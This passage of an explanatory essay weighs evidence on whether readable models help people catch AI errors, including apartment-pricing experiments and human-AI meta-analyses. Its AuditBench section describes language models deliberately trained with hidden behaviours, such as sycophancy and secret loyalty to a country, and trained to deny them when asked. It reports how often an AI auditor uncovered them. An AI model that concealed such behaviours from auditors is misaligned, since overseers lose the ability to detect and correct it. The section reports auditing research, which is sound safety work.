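| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
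| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who were good at identifying birds seem to have known when to overrule the AI, while people who were bad at spotting fake reviews overruled it when they should have followed it. The meta-analysis did not find that explanations help people in the latter group on average, though supporters of explanations hope they will.

That average is limited evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues mostly had to compare experiments that offered explanations with different experiments that didn't, so other differences between the experiments could hide an effect. The average could also be near zero because some explanations helped and others did harm.

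The same three researchers later found a more favourable result for generative AI, such as chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with an AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. This time, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation.

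The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. They also excluded simple predictive models. A chatbot's explanation is usually more text from the same black box, which may teach the user something about the task without revealing how the chatbot reached its answer. The result supports asking chatbots for explanations, but it gives no reason to expect that a judge will decide better with a rule list.

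### Missing the extra bathrooms

A readable formula should be most useful when the model is wrong. The price model has an obvious flaw, because it adds 350,000 dollars for each extra bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment has. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended the test with two apartments chosen to expose this flaw. One, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had sold for 649,000 dollars, but the two-input model priced it at 1.19 million. The other was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and both models priced it at about 1.5 million.

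The short formula showed that bathrooms added $1.05 million to the model's price for the invented apartment. Yet people who saw a formula corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. In the first experiment, their estimates were about $37,000 closer to the model's inflated price. On the real apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction. A later analysis found larger price errors among people who saw a formula, but the researchers had not registered a prediction about this. People with no model made the best estimates for that apartment.

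The published statistics allow a comparison across all four experiments. The last column shows how much closer people with a visible formula stayed to the mistaken prediction, in standard deviations:

| Experiment | Invented apartment | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.19 |
| 2: prices a tenth as high | 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.34 |
| 3: own estimate first | 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.01 |
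| 4: no warning | 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.37 |
| 4: no warning | 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | 0.35 |
| 4: warning | 3 bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.00 |
| 4: warning | 3 bathrooms, 350 square feet | 0.16 |

The harm almost vanished in the third experiment, where people had estimated every price before they heard of the model. The researchers saw two possible reasons. First, people who make their own estimate first have to look closely at the apartment, and may notice the bathrooms before a formula distracts them. Second, people in the first two experiments gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, which may have pulled their estimates up, while those without it had often guessed too low because they wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout.

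The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the idea that the formula was a distraction. The researchers no longer asked participants to guess the model's prediction, so a high guess could not affect their estimates. Half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people shown the formula again did worse than those who weren't. With it, both groups corrected the model more, and the researchers found no significant difference between them.

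Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that too much information probably made people overlook the odd layout. This is plausible but not certain, because the warning told people almost exactly what was wrong and so could have worked whatever the cause. People may also have trusted the prediction more because they could see the arithmetic behind it. For the smaller apartment, the remaining difference of 0.16 was too uncertain to show whether the warning had removed the harm or only halved it.

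The harm was modest, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants judges or doctors to catch errors by reading a formula during each decision. The two remedies that worked were a warning about unusual cases and a first estimate made without the model. Neither requires a transparent model. For example, a separate program can flag unusual patients for a black box. The researchers also suggest hiding the formula until the user asks for it, but they did not test this.

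### Searching for hidden faults

A judge who uses a score has a few minutes to notice that one prediction is wrong, while an auditor may have weeks to find out whether the whole model has a fault. In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and measure how often auditors find it with and without a particular tool. The gain from the tool is close to the debugging utility in the break-even calculation, except that the auditors only have to identify the fault, not repair it.

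Earlier audits covered only a handful of models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours when asked.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

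| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat, and many varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, and many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and many plain texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The three successful tools in the table treat the model as a black box. In each case, a second AI wrote many prompts and the auditor read the model's responses. When the auditor had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

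Tools for looking inside the model helped less. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had received the milder training against confessing. The rate stayed at about 34% on versions that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model. The auditor succeeded only 22.3% of the time with a tool that changed the model's internal activity to push it toward honesty.

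Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, sometimes couldn't separate the relevant output from noise, and sometimes noticed the right clue but didn't draw the correct conclusion from it. This is the gap between theoretic and behavioural value that Guo and colleagues describe. A more capable auditor might close part of the gap, so the low scores don't prove that the tools reveal nothing useful.

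This experiment also provides little evidence about fully transparent models, because its tools gave only partial views of a black box with 70 billion weights, and nobody could have read the whole calculation. An auditor with a three-rule list would have a much easier task. The planted behaviours may be unusual too. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which uses a similar method to compare tools, warns that the results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model. It is unclear whether a tool that finds planted behaviours will also find those that arise by accident.

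The audit is most useful as evidence about testing a model from the outside, which is the alternative to transparency. With well-designed tests, the auditor found 58% of the hidden behaviours instead of 35.5%. If a hospital could improve its black-box tests that much, a readable model would add less protection. But the hospital would still miss many faults, and the auditor in this experiment knew that each model had one.

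### What ten-minute tasks leave out

Defenders of transparent models can reply that these experiments tested the wrong people on the wrong tasks. The participants who priced apartments were lay people with at most ten practice apartments, and their pay did not depend on their accuracy. Bell and colleagues' school staff knew the field but had no connection to the pupils in the records. A doctor who uses the same score every day for a year might learn its weak points and see at a glance which input produced a strange result. The 2026 meta-analysis gives this reply some support, because crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, but the 2024 one found no significant difference between types of participant.

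A better argument for the defenders is that transparency can help experts find a model's flaws. In the apartment experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from their own model's weights that it would overprice a small apartment with many bathrooms, and they used this flaw to design the test. The same formula hindered lay people who were pricing one apartment after another. In the pneumonia case, researchers likewise found the asthma rule during development, not at a patient's bedside.

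This is still only an anecdote about fault-finding, from researchers who had built the model themselves and wanted to find something wrong with it. They expected the search to be harder with a black box, but they didn't try it. Someone who thought to test bathrooms could have entered the same apartment with one, two and three bathrooms and seen the prediction rise by 350,000 dollars each time. Reading the formula has a clear advantage only if nobody thinks to test the right input, or if the model has too many inputs to test in every combination.

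The researchers mention other benefits that their experiments did not measure. Officials may need to confirm that a score doesn't use race, and people may be more willing to adopt a model they find simple. If they are, the short formula could improve many decisions just by being adopted, since it helped people as much as any other version did.

The defenders' reply therefore works better for some claims than for others. The experiments provide little evidence about whether developers build safer models when they can read them, but they are relevant to Rudin's claim that a judge can use a visible formula to adjust a score. A judge with a full list of hearings has some of the same problems as the participants, who had to apply a formula to one case after another and notice what it left out. Long experience might make judges better at noticing omissions, or it might make them stop looking for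 them.

### An experiment with experts

To test the claim about development, researchers could give teams of data scientists and doctors the same hospital records and a few weeks to build a model that predicts which patients need intensive care. Some teams would have to build a transparent model, while others would build a black box and could use any post-hoc explanation or outside test. All teams would get the same budget, so the comparison would account for the extra time it takes to build a transparent model.

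The records would contain several planted faults of the kinds that occur in practice. For example, a treatment could make a dangerous illness look harmless, as with asthma, or a clerk could have entered missing values as zero. The teams would know that faults were possible, but not how many or what kind. The researchers would count the faults each team repaired and the correct patterns it removed by mistake. They would then test every finished model on clean records to see whether better repairs made up for a less flexible model.

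The number of teams needed depends on how much reading the model helps. Suppose each team faces one main fault. If reading raised the share of teams that repaired it from 20% to 70%, about 15 teams in each group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take nearly 100 teams in each group, which may be more than anyone would fund.

Testing the claim about daily use would require a longer study. Doctors could work with one finished model for six months, with half able to see its formula and the rest seeing only its predictions. Half of each group would also get warnings about unusual patients. Occasionally, the researchers would mix in archived cases with known outcomes, including some that the model gets badly wrong. Because these cases are archived, no patient's care would depend on the doctors' answers.

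They would compare the doctors' decisions on these cases in the first month and the sixth. If doctors who see the formula are at first worse at catching errors than doctors who don't, but later become better, a ten-minute experiment would have led to the wrong conclusion about expert use. If they are still worse after six months, the hospital should show the formula only to its developers and auditors and give doctors the warnings.
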